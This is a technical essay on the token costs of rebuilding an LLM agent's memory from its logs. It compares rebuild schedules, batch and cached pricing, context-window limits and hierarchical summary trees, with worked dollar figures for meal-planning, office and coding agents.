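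Storage grows much faster if the program saves the complete input of every model call. With 100 calls a day and an average input of 50,000 tokens, the log would reach 7.3 gigabytes in a year, a hundred times as much. The program can avoid most of this growth by saving each message once and recording each input as a list of entry numbers.

Reading the log costs more than storing it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the company's mid-range model in late 2026. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the same prices for the model OpenAI recommends for everyday work. At $2 per million input tokens, reading one day of the log costs 10 cents, and the whole year $36.50.

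These prices won't last. OpenAI announced a small model called GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 and cut its price by 80 per cent about five weeks later (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). But a price cut lowers the cost of every schedule by the same factor, so the ratios between their costs should last longer than the dollar amounts.

### How the cost depends on the schedule

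If a model rebuilds the memory every day, it reads one day of the log on the first day, two on the second and 365 on the last. That adds up to 66,795 days' worth of log, or about $6,680. Less frequent rebuilds cost far less:

| When the model rebuilds | Tokens read over the year | Input cost | Longest gap between rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 3,340 million | $6,680 | 1 day |
| Every week | 482 million | $965 | 7 days |
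| Every month | 119 million | $237 | About 30 days |
| Each time the log doubles | 26 million | $51 | 128 days |
| Once, at the end | 18 million | $37 | 365 days |

In general, suppose the agent runs for *T* steps and a model rebuilds the memory every *N* steps. The rebuilds read *N*, 2*N*, 3*N* and so on up to *T* steps of log, which adds up to

*T*²/2*N* + *T*/2.

With many rebuilds, the second term is small and the total is close to *T*²/2*N*. Running the agent for twice as long at the same interval therefore roughly quadruples the total.

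The bound on drift that Lam and colleagues propose grows with *N*, the number of steps between rebuilds, because errors can pile up until a rebuild clears them. Halving the interval halves that part of the bound and roughly doubles the amount of reading. If each step adds at most ε of error, the product of the two is about ε*T*²/2 for any fixed interval.

The first-pass error limits the benefit of rebuilding more often. Suppose each step adds at most 0.001 of error, and each rebuild leaves 0.05. The bound is then 0.080 with monthly rebuilds, 0.057 with weekly ones and 0.051 with daily ones. Moving from monthly to weekly rebuilds costs another $727 and lowers the bound by 0.023, while moving from weekly to daily costs another $5,715 and lowers it by only 0.006. At that point, the designer would do better to spend the money on reducing the 0.05, for example by having a second model check the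 new statements.

### Why rebuilding at each doubling is cheap

A program that rebuilds the memory each time the log doubles does so on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256. Each rebuild reads twice as much as the previous one, so the earlier rebuilds together read less than the latest one. The total amount read is therefore always less than twice the length of the log. For a year's log, the rebuilds cost under $73 in total, even if the last one falls on the last day.

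The schedule takes little computation because it allows long chains of updates between rebuilds. Between the rebuilds on days 128 and 256, a model updates the memory 127 times in a row, and a fact from the first day reaches a rewrite depth of 128. The gaps between rebuilds keep growing. Just before a rebuild, the chain covers half the agent's life, so the bound on drift still rises with *T*, at half the rate of a memory that is never rebuilt.

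Over ten years, weekly rebuilds would cost about $95,000, because the total amount of reading grows with the square of the time. Rebuilding at each doubling would cost less than $730, but the last gap between rebuilds could be as long as five years. A designer who can't accept either might keep the doubling schedule but rebuild a few important items, such as allergies and permissions, much more often from the entries they link to.

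### Output tokens, batches and smaller models

The model's output also adds to the cost of a rebuild. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. If the model summarizes a day's log in 2,500 tokens, writing one token for every twenty it reads, the output adds 25% to the input cost. In practice, compaction often shortens text more than this. *Contextual Memory Virtualisation* (Santoni, 2026) describes coding sessions in which Claude Code's automatic compaction reduced 132,000 tokens of messages to 2,300, or about one in 57.

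Merging the daily summaries into a single text adds about 5 per cent to the cost, which brings one full rebuild of the year's log to about $48. Checking the result costs little by comparison. If the finished memory has 100 statements and the log entries supporting each one come to 1,000 tokens, a second model can read them all for 20 cents.

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for batch requests, which they process when they have capacity instead of immediately. Batch requests suit periodic rebuilds because the agent can keep using the old memory until the new one is ready. The full rebuild then costs about $24, and a year of weekly rebuilds costs about $482 for input instead of $965.

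A smaller model saves much more. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and five times as much above that. If the log is split into one-day parts, the model could read the whole year for $1.83, and daily rebuilds would cost $334 a year, not counting output. But Joshi's comparison of memory writers showed that a weaker model writes a less useful memory, and rebuilding daily with one may only repeat the errors it made the first time.

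Reading the memory on every call also costs money, and can cost more than rebuilding it. If an agent makes 100 calls a day and each includes a memory of 10,000 tokens, reading the memory costs $730 a year at Claude Sonnet 5.5's ordinary input price, twenty times the cost of reading the whole log once. Supplying original records instead of a memory costs even more. In the simplest customer support tasks that Mishra and Mishra tested, an agent given its full history cost 2.7 times as much per session as an agent without memory, and those histories covered only a few sessions.

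### Prompt caching

Prompt caching reduces that $730. When a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier work on that text and charge less. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, caching text costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price for five minutes, or twice the ordinary price for an hour. Each later read from the cache costs a twentieth of the ordinary price. If every call could read the 10,000-token memory from the cache, those reads would cost about $37 a year.

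A program that rebuilds memory once a day can't reuse the previous day's cache, because the cache expires after an hour. Otherwise caching would suit a log that only grows at the end, since yesterday's log is always the beginning of today's. The program could read the log every hour to keep it in the cache, but even if each reading renewed the hour, 24 readings at a twentieth of the price would cost 1.2 times as much as one fresh reading.

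Caching helps when a model reads the same part of the log several times within a few minutes. A designer might want one pass for facts and another for standing rules, or three runs of the same prompt to see how much the results vary. The first pass costs 1.25 times the ordinary price and the next two cost 0.05 times that price each, so three passes cost 1.35 times as much as one ordinary pass. For the year's log, three passes cost $49 with caching and $110 without it. The log has to come before the instructions in the prompt, because caching only works on text that matches from the beginning.

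Rebuilding memory in the middle of a session can also make the agent's next call more expensive. If the program replaces the memory near the start of the context, everything after it no longer matches the cache, and the model has to process it all again at the higher, uncached price.

Santoni estimated this effect for another kind of change to the context. His program makes a shorter copy of a coding session's log by removing images and long tool outputs, and keeps the remaining user and model messages word for word. It also skips anything before the latest compaction, which accounts for most of the largest reductions. The shorter context saves money on every later turn, but the first turn after the cut is expensive. For 76 real coding sessions, Santoni calculated when the savings would make up for the cost of that first turn.

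An average session, which had 84,000 tokens and was cut by 20 per cent, illustrates his cost model. He assumed that 90 per cent of the tokens on an ordinary turn come from the cache. At Claude Opus 4.6 prices, an ordinary turn costs 9.0 cents before the cut and 7.2 cents after it. The first turn after the cut costs 42 cents, 33 cents more than usual, because nothing is cached yet. At savings of 1.8 cents a turn, the change pays for itself on turn 20.

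The results for real sessions depended on how much there was to remove:

| Sessions | Number | Average reduction | Average turn on which the cut paid for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 15% tool output | 12 | 39% | 10 |
| Less than 15% tool output | 64 | 17% | 40 |
| All | 76 | 20% | 35 |

These averages are probably too optimistic. Santoni counted every session that needed more than 60 turns as needing 60, including sessions in which the program found almost nothing to remove. All 76 sessions came from one person, and he assumed the cache rate rather than measuring it from bills. He also didn't test whether the agent worked as well with the shorter context.

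Cheaper cache reads make such changes less attractive. Cached text cost a tenth of the ordinary price with Claude Opus 4.6 and costs a twentieth with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At the newer ratio, the average session in the example would break even on turn 26 instead of turn 20, because each turn saves less.

A rebuilt memory is usually about as long as the one it replaces, so it brings no savings on later turns to offset the expensive first turn after the swap. With 84,000 tokens of session after the memory, the swap costs about 20 cents on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A program can avoid this small cost by waiting for the next session, when the cache has normally expired anyway. An urgent correction, such as adding a nut allergy missing from the old memory, easily justifies paying the 20 cents to swap immediately.

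### When the log no longer fits in the context window

A context window of one million tokens holds about twenty days of this agent's log, or slightly less after leaving room for the instructions and the answer. While the log still fits, a model can read all of it in one pass, and the new memory has a rewrite depth of one. The full year's log must be split into at least 19 parts, each summarized separately. If a model then merges those summaries into one text, the rewrite depth is two.

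Filling the window each time means fewer parts and merges, but it can raise the price. OpenAI charges twice as much per input token for prompts above 272,000 tokens with its flagship model, according to its documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*. With this model, reading the year's log would cost $365 in parts that fill the window and about $183 in 68 shorter parts. Anthropic charges a single rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at any length up to a million tokens.

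Models have also had trouble with very long inputs, although this changed quickly during 2026. In one common test, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) reports scores for three models with the same advertised context window. At one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 per cent between 512,000 and one million tokens. GPT-5.2 had scored 98.2 per cent, but on inputs of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and its window ended at 256,000.

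Scores had improved by September. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models on his weblog, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on OpenAI's eight-request test between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 per cent between 512,000 and one million. The best models now make few errors when finding a known item in a long text.

Rebuilding memory is harder than the retrieval test. The test question tells the model what to look for, but a model summarising a log has to notice a single remark about nuts without knowing that anyone will ask about it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries of long histories kept far fewer standing instructions than summaries of short ones. The tests used models weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better, but a high retrieval score doesn't show that they will.

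Until someone measures this for current models, short parts are the safer choice, even though they need more merging. With one part for each day, a rebuild produces 365 summaries of 2,500 tokens each, or 912,500 tokens in total. One very long call could just about merge them all at depth two. Merging twenty at a time adds a level but keeps each call to 50,000 tokens.

### A tree of summaries

If a rebuild has to summarise the log in parts anyway, the program can keep those summaries and reuse them. For example, each evening a model summarises that day's log once, directly from the source. Every twenty days, a model merges the last twenty daily summaries into one. The agent reads a top-level text made from the twenty-day summaries and any daily summaries not yet merged.

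After a year there are 365 daily summaries, 18 finished twenty-day summaries and five days left over. Facts in the top-level text have a rewrite depth of at most three, compared with up to 365 in a daily rolling summary. After ten years, one more level of merging would keep each merge at about the same size and raise the maximum depth to four.

The tree is also cheap, because no model rereads old parts of the log. Over the year, the daily summaries cost about $46 including output, the twenty-day merges cost about $2, and writing a new top-level text every evening costs $42. The total is about $90 at ordinary prices and half that at batch prices, whereas daily rebuilds from the whole log cost $6,680 for input alone.

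Corrections are also cheap. If the user deletes a message from March, a model has to rewrite only that day's summary, the twenty-day summary above it and the top-level text, which costs less than 50 cents. In a rolling summary, the deleted fact could be anywhere in the text.

A daily rebuild from the log gives a model a new chance every day to notice the nut allergy. In the tree, a model reads each day's messages only once, and if its summary omits the allergy, no later merge can restore it. The model also has to choose what to keep without knowing what will matter later, and Luo and colleagues found that models often misjudge this.

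Patterns spread over several days are also easy to miss. If a user corrects the agent's date format once in each of three weeks, each correction may seem too trivial to include in that day's summary, and the merged memory will then miss the pattern. A model could catch such patterns by reading the current memory along with the day's log, but then an error in the memory could affect the new summary, and summaries would again depend on earlier summaries.

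The tree also cuts heavily despite its low depth, as any merged summary does. Its top-level text has 2,500 tokens to cover 365 days, or about seven tokens a day. A rolling summary of the same length has no more room, but it usually drops a little at a time, so a depth of three in the tree could lose more facts than a depth of ten in the chain.

The lower levels make up for some of this if the agent can reach them. Ehrlich and Blackman describe the tree in LCM as a map of the session at several levels of detail. They argue that a text search works only if the agent already knows which words to look for, and that a search by meaning returns fragments without the conversation around them. An agent can instead follow links from a summary down to the right day and then to the original messages. But no study found so far measures how many facts survive in such a tree over a year.

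The program can combine a tree with periodic rebuilds. It maintains the tree every day and has a model rewrite all the daily summaries from the log when there is a reason to, such as a better model or a new rule about what to keep. Each complete rewrite costs about $48, so four a year would still cost less than monthly full rebuilds.

### Which agents can afford which schedule

For a single user of the meal-planning assistant, cost hardly matters. If each weekly session adds 5,000 tokens, the log grows by 260,000 tokens a year, and rebuilding the memory after every session costs about $14 a year for input. The log fits into a one-million-token window for nearly four years, so the depth can stay at one. But a company with a million such users would pay about $14 million a year for weekly rebuilds, or about $630,000 if it rebuilt each memory only when that user's log had doubled.

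The tree is cheap for an office assistant that logs 50,000 tokens a day, even with an occasional full rewrite. Weekly rebuilds at $965 make sense if a mistake would be expensive, as with an agent that places orders for a company. Daily rebuilds are hard to justify at $2 per million tokens because they lower the bound on drift so little. They become affordable with a model as cheap as Claude Haiku 5.5, if its summaries are good enough.

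Rebuilding memory for a coding agent that logs five million tokens a day costs a hundred times as much as for the office assistant. Reading a year's log once costs $3,650, and weekly rebuilds would cost about $96,000 over the year. But most of the log is tool output, and the current state of the work is in the files. If the user's own messages make up 1 per cent of the log, a rebuild that reads only those messages costs no more than one for the office assistant, and it still covers the rules and goals that no file contains.

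Such an agent can rely on search for the rest of the log. According to OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Codex can now keep notes across context windows instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. The earlier windows stay searchable, so the model can look up a requirement or test result missing from its notes, and it uses tokens to read old text only when it needs that text.

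When a single action can do serious harm, it may be better to rebuild memory just before that action than on fixed dates. In the purchasing test by Cerruti and colleagues, two ordinary updates after a rebuild undid most of its benefit. An agent that can spend money could therefore rebuild its record of permissions before each large payment. If the log entries about permissions come to 100,000 tokens, reading them costs 20 cents.
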